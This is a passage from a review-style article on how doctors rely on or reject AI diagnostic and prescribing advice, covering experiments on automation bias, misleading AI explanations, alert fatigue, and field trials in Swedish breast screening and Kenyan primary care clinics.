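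If a suggestion works as an anchor, its effect should depend on whether people see it before or after they form their own opinion. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with photographs of skin. In one experiment, 623 members of the public had to tell melanoma from harmless moles. In the other, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming a disease without a list to choose from. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the AI's answer first or to give their own first.

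Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only in cases where the AI was also right. Seeing the AI's advice first raised the share of deferential people by about 8 percentage points among the public, though this could be due to chance. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in the group whose advice came with an explanation written by a language model. But the order made no significant difference to final accuracy. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found one that had tested the order. Clinicians in that study did better when they saw the AI's recommendation first. So there is good evidence that people move towards a suggestion, but much less evidence that showing it later prevents errors.

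### Searching less once there is an answer

A person who already has an answer may stop looking for evidence. This can produce omission errors, because an image without AI marks looks as if it has already been checked. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Automation bias in action* by tracking the eyes of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service as they examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. They deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, these included 14 false negatives, in which the AI missed a cancer, and 14 false positives.

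For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI (about ten cancers) and 39% with it (five or six). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also made fewer and shorter fixations on these cases when they used the AI. This is the most direct evidence that readers searched less. But eye movements cannot show whether readers missed a cancer because they looked less, or looked less after deciding that nothing was there.

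The same influence on attention can be useful. In a different eye-tracking study, described in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), AI support improved cancer detection and helped radiologists spend more of their attention on suspicious areas. But when an AI directs attention towards some areas, it also directs it away from others, including any where it has missed a cancer.

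People's explanations for changing their minds suggest that several mechanisms operate at once. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who revised a grade gave a fairly even mix of reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they were, trust in the AI was the main reason. These are the residents' own accounts, and people do not always know what influenced them.

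### Trust learned from correct answers

Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions because they expected radiologists to learn to trust the system. It would have been reasonable to do so. Under Laplace's rule of succession, someone who starts with no idea how accurate a system is, and then sees it give n correct answers in a row, should estimate the chance that the next one is correct as

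(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten correct answers, this estimate is 11/12, or 92%. In the 40 cases that followed, the suggestions were correct only 70% of the time. But every radiologist saw the same kind of opening run, so the experiment does not show how much that run contributed to their later mistakes. Measuring this would require a comparison group that saw an error early on.

People can also learn a specific mistake from an AI that is usually right. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, an experiment by Vicente and Matute (2023), people classified simulated tissue samples by whether they contained more dark or light cells. An AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 samples but was wrong on every sample with a 40/60 mix. People who had followed the advice tended to repeat this error later without the AI. They needed no medical knowledge to see the mistake, because the cells were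 visible in every sample.

Trust can also fall. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, studied 94 radiographers and radiography students who looked for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. The AI was right on only 12 of the study's 21 examinations, and participants reported less trust in it by the end. Each participant saw just three examinations, yet the physicians in Experiment 1 of *Doctors vs. Algorithms* rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average after seeing 60 patients with worthless labels.

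One explanation for this contrast is that one kind of error is easier to see than the other. A radiographer who can see a fracture knows at once that an AI is wrong to call the bone normal. But when a patient labelled "low sensitivity" recovers after treatment, the recovery does not prove the label wrong, because the AI predicted only that recovery was less likely. Detecting the error requires comparing many patients. Predictions about risk and response to treatment are often like this, so doctors who use them may have little chance to learn from the AI's mistakes.

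### Time pressure and the cost of checking

Half of the estimates in the tumour-cell study had a ten-second countdown. The experts' average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. They abandoned correct answers equally often, 19 times in 280 estimates under each condition. But when they did, their final estimates were further from the truth, by 27.8 percentage points on average with the countdown and 19.4 without. With only 19 cases in each group, that difference is uncertain. A countdown is also an imperfect substitute for a busy clinic, where doctors can take longer over one patient if they spend less time on another.

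Relying on advice more when time is short can be sensible. The countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they worked alone, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had the AI. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar result from another study, in which AI support offset the harm that a time limit did to diagnosis. But a person in a hurry also has less time to notice when the advice is wrong.

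Some advice takes much longer to check than other advice. A radiologist can look at a spot that an AI marks on a mammogram, but checking a language model's proposed diagnosis for a complicated patient may take as much work as making the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests this could explain why AI has improved detection in breast screening and colonoscopy more clearly than it has improved open-ended diagnosis. He treats this as a hypothesis because none of the trials he reviewed varied the difficulty of checking while keeping everything else the same.

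Explanations of an AI's advice do not reliably help people check it, though designers often add them for that purpose. Michigan Engineering describes a study in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with the help of an AI that highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray it had used. The highlights were meant to help clinicians notice when a biased model was relying on the wrong features. Jackson and colleagues list this study among six in which explanations had no effect on performance. Five others found that explanations improved performance, and two found that they made it worse.

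### Fluent explanations

Language models can justify wrong answers as smoothly as right ones. Xu and colleagues compared four versions of the same advice. One showed only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The other three added a heat map, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. A separate classifier made the prediction, and GPT-4V then generated reasons for it.

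The classifier's correct predictions raised the public's accuracy by 8.6 percentage points without an explanation and by 13.4 with a written one, while its wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 14.6 and 21.1 points respectively. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma. GPT-4V pointed out that the two halves of the mole did not match, which is a warning sign of melanoma but also occurs in harmless moles. A dermatologist might recognise this as weak evidence, but most people would not.

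The AI was right in ten of every 12 cases, so written explanations still gave the public the largest overall gain:

(10/12 × 13.4) − (2/12 × 21.1) ≈ 7.7 percentage points

The same calculation for the prediction alone gives about 4.7. On these figures, written explanations do better than the prediction alone when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would therefore choose the version that misled people most when the AI was wrong. Average accuracy is not a good enough basis for that choice in melanoma, where a missed case can be fatal.

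Xu and colleagues think people accept a coherent story more easily than a heat map they have to interpret. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. But the written explanations differed from the other versions in content as well as style, and the researchers acknowledge that their prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. The experiment does not show how much of the effect came from fluency alone.

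The format of an explanation also affects whether doctors follow wrong advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several formats a language model could use to support a radiology diagnosis. Physicians did best when the model set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses, a familiar format in medicine.

### Does expertise protect people?

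In most of these experiments, more experienced people followed wrong advice less. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists were still right 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a clearer difference among nine readers of brain scans. When an AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called normal fell from 63% to 23%. For moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each of the brain scan percentages comes from only 30 readings.

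Xu and colleagues also concluded that expertise protects people from wrong advice, because wrong predictions had almost no effect on the accuracy of primary care physicians. But before these physicians saw the AI, their first choice of diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy could not fall much further. A physician could also be labelled "deferential" without ever following the AI, because someone who is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of getting both of any two cases wrong.

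The 320 medical students who did the same task are a better comparison. They relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, and the share who were deferential was about 7 percentage points higher. This supports the view that expertise helps, but the difference is modest.

Experts may follow wrong advice less often partly because they follow any advice less often. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors of ear medicine accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of the cases where they had initially disagreed with it, compared with 80% for junior residents and 84% for senior residents. When the professors in this study rejected the AI's diagnosis, their own final diagnosis was right in only 11 of 26 cases, and they would usually have done better to accept the AI's.

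Jackson and colleagues' review included ten studies that examined how expertise affects decisions. Five found that experts agreed with AI less often, and five found no clear relationship. Two studies looked specifically at wrong advice and found that experts were less likely to follow it. Clinicians who were less sure of their initial decision were more likely to switch to the AI's answer, which is sensible if their confidence reflects their ability.

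However, people can become more confident after seeing wrong advice, so their confidence is not a useful warning sign and gives them no reason to ask for a second opinion. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 study of 50 general practitioners, wrong advice about skin lesions reduced correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7 points.

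### Would better tools mislead people less?

Correct advice helped people in many of the same studies. In the ear study, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors after seeing the AI's diagnosis and replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one in 46 cases. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with their initial diagnosis, so its advice is very unlikely to have caused the switch. General practitioners in the 2021 study also did 13 to 17 percentage points better when the advice was right.

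The settings are also artificial. Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical environments, and 12 used a simulated AI. A doctor reading a written case cannot examine the patient, ask a colleague or wait to see how the illness develops, any of which might reveal an error. A wrong answer also harms no patient and carries no risk of a lawsuit. These differences could make doctors more or less careful than they are at work, so the experiments show that doctors are susceptible to wrong advice but not how often it harms patients.

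The most obvious difference from practice is the number of errors. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the main set in the mammogram experiment and half of the altered set in the GPT-4o trial, far more than a good tool would produce. If very experienced radiologists kept the same accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, their overall accuracy would be

82.3% × (1 − w) + 45.5% × w

where w is the share of suggestions that are wrong. This gives 71% when w is 30%, as in the experiment, and 80% when w is 5%.

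But radiologists may become less accurate on wrong suggestions as these become rarer, because better advice gives people less reason to check it, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. A better tool would then cause fewer errors in total, but radiologists would be less likely to catch each mistake it made. This is hard to test because rare errors provide little data. The 27 radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw 324 wrong suggestions in total, but would have seen only about 11 if one suggestion in a hundred had been wrong.

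## When do people reject or rework the advice?

Berger and colleagues reanalysed cases where people disagreed with an AI. When the AI was right, people kept their own answer about two-thirds of the time. Ignoring good advice can harm a patient as much as following bad advice. People can also change a recommendation rather than simply accept or refuse it.

### Reworking a recommendation

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied a system that recommends fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. For each patient, the system finds the 100 most similar cases in past intensive-care records and groups them by treatment. The 12 possible treatments combine one of four fluid plans (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or diuretics) with one of three vasopressor plans (none, one or several). The system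 recommends the combination with the lowest death rate.

The researchers first tested the system on the records of 6,928 other patients, giving more weight to those whose doctors had treated them as the system would have. They used a scale on which survival earns 15 points and death loses 15, with small adjustments for changes in how ill the patient was. Following the system scored 2.97 points higher than the original clinicians' decisions. But this advantage disappeared in complex cases, where the system scored 2.98 points lower than the clinicians for patients with many kinds of abnormal results and 1.43 lower for patients whose plausible treatments differed widely. Either deficit could be due to chance, but in both groups the system did significantly worse, relative to the clinicians, than with other patients. Severe illness alone did not have this effect.

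In late 2025, 228 US critical care physicians each worked through four to six complex cases. For each patient, they chose a plan for the next four hours from 14 to 16 options. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one format of advice and withheld the advice in one case. Five specialists had already rated every plan, and a choice counted as optimal if no other plan for that patient was rated higher.

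| Advice | What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if always followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only the case | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | The plan with the lowest predicted risk of death | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | Two or three plans with a low predicted risk | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | One to three plans with the highest predicted risk | 42.9% | 43.2% |

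Physicians did not perform significantly differently with any advice format than without advice, so the experiment does not show that the advice helped. They did significantly better when shown a single recommendation than when shown options to avoid. Those who saw the single recommendation also did far better than they would have by always following it, since it was a top-rated plan in only about two of the six cases.

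Part of the explanation is that physicians often chose a plan adjacent to the recommended one, meaning that it matched on fluids or vasopressors and was one step away on the other. For example, if the system recommended up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, the same fluid with one vasopressor would be adjacent. When the recommendation was poor, physicians who saw it chose an adjacent plan in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% for unaided physicians. When it was good, they did so in 21.3% of decisions, compared with 48.7% for unaided physicians. The increase with poor advice could be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes is statistically significant. With poor advice, adjacent plans were also much more likely to be optimal than plans further away. Sivaraman and colleagues call this kind of adjustment "advice adaptation". In one case, the share of physicians who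 chose to give a vasopressor depending on the patient's response to fluid rose by 24 percentage points, even though the system could not recommend conditional plans.

The researchers think that disagreeing with the system made physicians reassess the patient. Seven participants wrote that the advice had made them think harder, and one felt that someone was "watching over me judging my decision". But anchoring could produce a similar pattern. If physicians moved one step towards any recommendation, those who started close to it would end up on it, and those who started further away would end up next to it. Unaided physicians chose adjacent plans more often when the recommendation was good, so more of them were only one step away. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and it is based on six cases. Cases where the best plan was far from the recommended one would better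 test whether physicians were correcting the advice or drifting towards it.

Physicians also accepted some poor advice unchanged. They chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions with advice, compared with 8.0% without it, and the increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones.

Physicians who saw a list of options to consider chose one of them in 38.5% of decisions, up from 15.6% without advice, whether or not the options were good. When a list of options to avoid was misleading, the share choosing a listed treatment fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. The researchers had expected these less prescriptive formats to leave more room for judgement. Physicians may have followed the lists because interpreting them takes effort, which leaves less attention for the patient.

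### Keeping one's own answer

A skin lesion is either benign or malignant, which leaves less room for compromise. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) had 223 dermatologists rate 24 images of lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). After each answer, the dermatologists saw an AI's rating and could revise their own. The researchers had set the AI to be wrong on five of the 24 images, and told the dermatologists that it was 80% accurate.

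The dermatologists were right 64% of the time alone and 65% of the time with the AI. If they had always followed its advice, they would have been right 79% of the time. They corrected only 139 of the 1,384 initial errors where the AI was right (10%), and kept 487 of the 569 correct answers where the AI was wrong (86%). Across both groups of cases, the AI was right 71% of the time, but the dermatologists' final answers were right only 32% of the time.

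The scoring makes the dermatologists look more resistant to advice than they were. Ratings between 41 and 60 counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 20 to 55 for a malignant lesion was still marked wrong despite taking much of the advice. However, the average weight of advice was only about 0.1, so most dermatologists barely changed their ratings.

Dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI accepted more of its correct advice but also more of its wrong advice, so more trust would not necessarily have solved the problem. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less. All the dermatologists knew how accurate the AI was, but they did not see their own results until the end. A dermatologist who expected to be right nine times in ten had good reason to keep their own answer.

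An earlier experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people also misjudge how much new information an AI provides. The researchers first released the results in 2023 and used an AI from 2019. In the experiment, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of abnormalities in chest X-rays, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

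The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists did use the predictions, which moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. They did better when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent but worse when its prediction was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

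Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(own odds)

An ideal reasoner has b = 1 and d = 1, and so multiplies their own odds by the full likelihood ratio. The radiologists had a d close to 1 but a b below 1, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both came from the same X-ray.

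Suppose a radiologist thinks there is an even chance of an abnormality, and the AI makes a prediction that is four times as likely when the abnormality is present as when it is absent. Much of this evidence comes from a shadow the radiologist has already considered, so the radiologist should multiply the odds by only 1.5, giving a probability of 60%. A radiologist who forgets the overlap but gives the AI only half the weight it deserves (b = 0.5) multiplies the odds by √4 = 2 and reaches 67%. So a person can undervalue an AI in general and still move too far towards a particular prediction. In the model, forgetting the overlap can make a person worse off than having no AI, while underweighting alone only reduces the AI's benefit.

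### Are people averse to algorithms?

One possible explanation for underreliance is algorithm aversion, a tendency to avoid algorithms even when they perform better than people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more likely to avoid a statistical forecaster after seeing it perform, even if they had seen it beat a human. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after both made the same mistake. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, cite earlier research in which people judged algorithms' errors more harshly than identical human errors.

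But the aversion is not universal. MIT's *How we really judge AI* contrasts the 2015 paper with one from 2019 in which people preferred advice from AI. It describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies that tried to reconcile the two findings by proposing that people consider how capable the AI is and whether the task calls for personal treatment. MIT Sloan gives the example of forecasting stock trends, for which people readily choose AI over human experts. Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), combined 440 results on consumers and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation, that depended strongly on context.

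People may also be more willing to consult an AI than to let it act for them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, by Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), 121 people considered using AI advisers for everyday dilemmas. They rejected all the advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult, but in 38% of choices about whom to let act on their behalf.

It is unclear how much of this applies to doctors. Neither the dermatologists nor the radiologists received the same advice from a human colleague, so their reluctance may have had nothing to do with its source. They may have overestimated themselves, as the students in Douer and Meyer's experiment seem to have done.

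*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This suggests that doctors might accept a treatment recommendation more readily if the software let them adjust it, though their adjustments could also make the recommendation worse.

### Alarms that are usually false

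Doctors reject drug alerts far more often than the experiments above suggest. At the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital, software compares each prescription with the patient's recorded allergies and interrupts the doctor if it finds a possible conflict. It uses fixed rules rather than machine learning. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 of these alerts in 2023, an average of 11 for each patient who had any. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

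Most of these overrides may have been justified. Only 9.7% of alerts involved the exact drug listed as an allergy, and the rest involved a related one. In 70% of cases, the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital might safely suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts. However, they inferred tolerance from staff giving the drug again, and did not check what happened to the patients.

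An alert system can be accurate by most standards and still produce mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose one prescription in 200 would cause an allergic reaction, and the software flags 90% of dangerous prescriptions and 10% of safe ones. Among 10,000 prescriptions, it would flag 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 995 of the 9,950 safe ones. Only 45 of the 1,040 alerts (4.3%) would be correct.

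A doctor who uses this system has about a 41% chance of seeing no true alert among the first 20. By the rule of succession, a doctor who has seen none should estimate the chance that the next alert is true as 1/22, or 4.5%, which is almost exactly right. The doctor is therefore correct to believe that alerts are usually false, but may start dismissing them without reading them and miss the 45 true ones.

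Making the software more sensitive would barely help. If it caught all 50 dangerous prescriptions, the share of alerts that were correct would rise only to 4.8%. If it instead flagged 1% of safe prescriptions rather than 10%, the share would rise to 31%.

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention from seeing too many alerts. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes it as a shift from analysing each alert to responding out of habit. In a British study that it cites, nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The alerts may not have been the cause, since nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients. At the Alabama hospital, physicians told the researchers that they often knew when a false alert was coming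 and picked a meaningless reason to get past it, so the reasons in an override log are weak evidence of what a doctor was thinking.

Hospitals can make some alerts harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2% and reminders 1%. But the hospital used different alert levels for different kinds of problem, so these figures do not show how much of the difference was due to the level itself. Stopping a prescription also does not mean that the alert was right, and a false alarm that doctors cannot easily dismiss may delay treatment.

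### Tools that doctors stop opening

Other tools give advice only when a doctor opens them, so doctors can reject the advice without seeing it. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, summarises a trial in *Nature Medicine* of SHAKED, a system built on several language models. The four-week trial included 1,138 patients in two parallel units of an emergency department, only one of which had the system. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

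The odds that a doctor would open the system also fell by 28% with each additional hour of a shift. A doctor with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 21% chance four hours later (odds of 0.72⁴, or 0.27). Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

Yesil attributes the decline in use during a shift to fatigue. That is plausible, but a department may also get busier as the shift goes on, and doctors may spend the last hours finishing work on patients they have already assessed. The decline over the four weeks could have a different cause, such as the novelty wearing off. Use also varied by task, and the odds of using the system were about three times as high for radiology consultations. If doctors open the tool mainly when they expect it to help, low use may do patients little harm, although tired doctors may be worse at recognising when they need help.

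### When rejecting advice helps

Rejecting advice improves decisions only if people reject wrong advice more often than right advice. The most obvious way to do this is to use information that the system lacks. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, software warned prescribers when a genetic test suggested that a patient would break down certain painkillers slowly. Prescribers overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before, but 4% for other patients. Previous use is relevant evidence, though it doesn't prove that the drug will be safe this time.

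The sepsis physicians also had case descriptions that included physical examinations and scans the model had not used. This may have helped them improve on its recommendations. A second opinion based on the same data is less useful, because the person and the system may make the same mistake.

Knowing where a system tends to fail also helps. The sepsis model did worse when the plausible treatments differed widely, which the software can detect before a doctor decides. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest flagging such cases and presenting the advice differently. Some alerts fail even more predictably. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that was meant to make hospital staff check a new patient's medicines, but also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. A clinician who knows this can safely dismiss the alert,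 though the hospital would do better to fix it.

People could learn these patterns from feedback, but it is often missing or misleading. A doctor who overrides an allergy alert will usually see no reaction, which makes the next override easier. If a patient does react, someone else may be treating them by then, and the doctor may not hear about it.

People may still accept wrong advice when they get immediate feedback. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 written cases each, with 11 wrong recommendations and ten right ones. After every case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct, and won or lost points. They still rejected 16.5% of the right recommendations and accepted 50% of the wrong ones, even though they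 reported less trust in the wrong ones on average. The researchers had fixed the order of right and wrong recommendations in advance, so feedback on one case gave participants little help in recognising the next error.

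## What happens when AI advises doctors in real care?

In a working clinic, the AI's mistakes arise on their own rather than being planted by researchers, and a doctor may never learn whether following its advice was an error. Doctors also have less time to consider the advice when other patients are waiting. Several studies have measured what happens under these conditions, the largest of them in breast screening.

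### One radiologist or two

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI could identify mammograms that didn't need a second reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with a commercial AI system. The AI scored each woman's images from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*.

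Radiologists still decided which women to call back for further tests, and could call back a woman with a low score. But the AI determined how many radiologists would examine each woman's images before anyone looked at them. If it gave a cancer a score of 4, only one radiologist, instead of two, had the chance to notice the cancer and disagree with the AI. The emergency department that sorts waiting patients by predicted risk has the same problem.

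Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Using a single reader for every woman would have halved it, so nearly nine in ten women must have had only one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez summarises.

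| Outcome | Reading with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Interval cancers are the most important outcome for judging the triage, because many of the cancers missed by a single reader would later be diagnosed this way. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly met its aim but did not establish that interval cancers fell. The headlines from AusDoc and from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which announced "fewer missed cancer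 cases", overstate this result.

Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) for the AI group. Its rise needs careful interpretation, because it goes up whenever screening finds more cancers, even if screening prevents no interval cancers. Reading with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would otherwise have been found at a later screening, or never. Finding a cancer two years earlier may save a woman's life, but overdiagnosis, which is finding a cancer that would never have caused symptoms, leads to needless treatment. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis. Somewhat reassuringly, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding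 tissue and are more often harmless.

MASAI also tested the scores, the highlighting and the single reading as a package, so it can't show whether one radiologist with AI highlighting is as good as two for a low-scoring image, or whether the gain came from radiologists having more time for the other images. At least one radiologist read every woman's images in MASAI, but Sánchez describes an earlier trial in 900 people with diabetes in which an AI looked for eye disease without a specialist checking the images. The AI detected 87.2% of cases and cleared 90.7% of people without the disease.

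### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship rather than a medical degree. Penda's AI Consult software checks the officer's work. Whenever the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the history, diagnosis or prescription, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell means moderate concerns, which the officer can read or ignore. A red alert opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can still leave the plan unchanged.

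*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much the timing of the AI check mattered. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, officers had often told the patient what would happen next and felt uncomfortable going back on it. Some officers also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. Officers still had the right to change the treatment, but it was much harder to use. Penda moved the checks earlier and coached officers to write during the visit.

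From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its officers. The study covered 39,849 visits, with 57 officers who had the tool and 49 who did not. Independent physicians then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing that the study involved an AI. The table covers March onward, after officers had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates follow from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error, both of which Korom and colleagues report.

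| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI Consult | Visits with an error, with AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These are large improvements for a tool that costs a few cents per patient, though half of visits still had a treatment error. However, the physicians judged the visits only from notes. Officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes (about 600 characters, against 490), so some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may be better record-keeping. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only slightly more often than chance about whether it contained an error. Since they did not know which officers had the tool, this disagreement probably made the measured effect smaller. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study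 and took part in the analysis.

### What made officers act on the alerts

At first, officers mostly worked as they had before. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning the last check of some part of the record still produced a red alert. AI Consult also ran silently for officers without access, so Penda knew which alerts they would have seen. In the first weeks, officers with and without access both left 35–40% of visits in red. During that month, the tool's effect on treatment errors was 4.3% and could have been due to chance.

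Penda then cut the average response time to under three seconds, because slow replies had been arriving too late to be useful. Experienced colleagues coached the officers, and managers told each officer how often they left visits in red and how they ranked among their peers. The rate of visits left in red fell to 20% with AI Consult and stayed at 40% without it. Good management contributed to the reduction in errors, but the study cannot separate the effect of the coaching from that of the alerts, because officers without the tool did not receive it.

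Ranking people by how rarely they leave an alert unresolved also discourages them from using their final authority. By the end, at least a tenth of the officers with AI Consult had no visits that ended in red. But the physicians found no important treatment error in about a third of the visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, so officers were probably right to leave some alerts unresolved. One officer complained that prescribing an injection produced a red alert even when the notes said the patient could not keep any medicine down. An officer who wants a good ranking might change a sound plan, or reword the notes until the alert disappears. Treatment errors also remained in 34% of the visits that ended with a green tick for treatment.

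Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two of which involved deaths. The AI's advice did not cause the harm in either case. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing an officer who did not have AI Consult. The silent version had produced red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. An infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after seeing an officer who did have AI Consult. The system had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen, but at that early stage alerts did not always appear on the screen, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them.

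### Did patients do better?

In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients whose officers had AI Consult said about a week later that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial, designed around patient outcomes, that ran at the same clinics between April and July 2025.

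The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed 9,347 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

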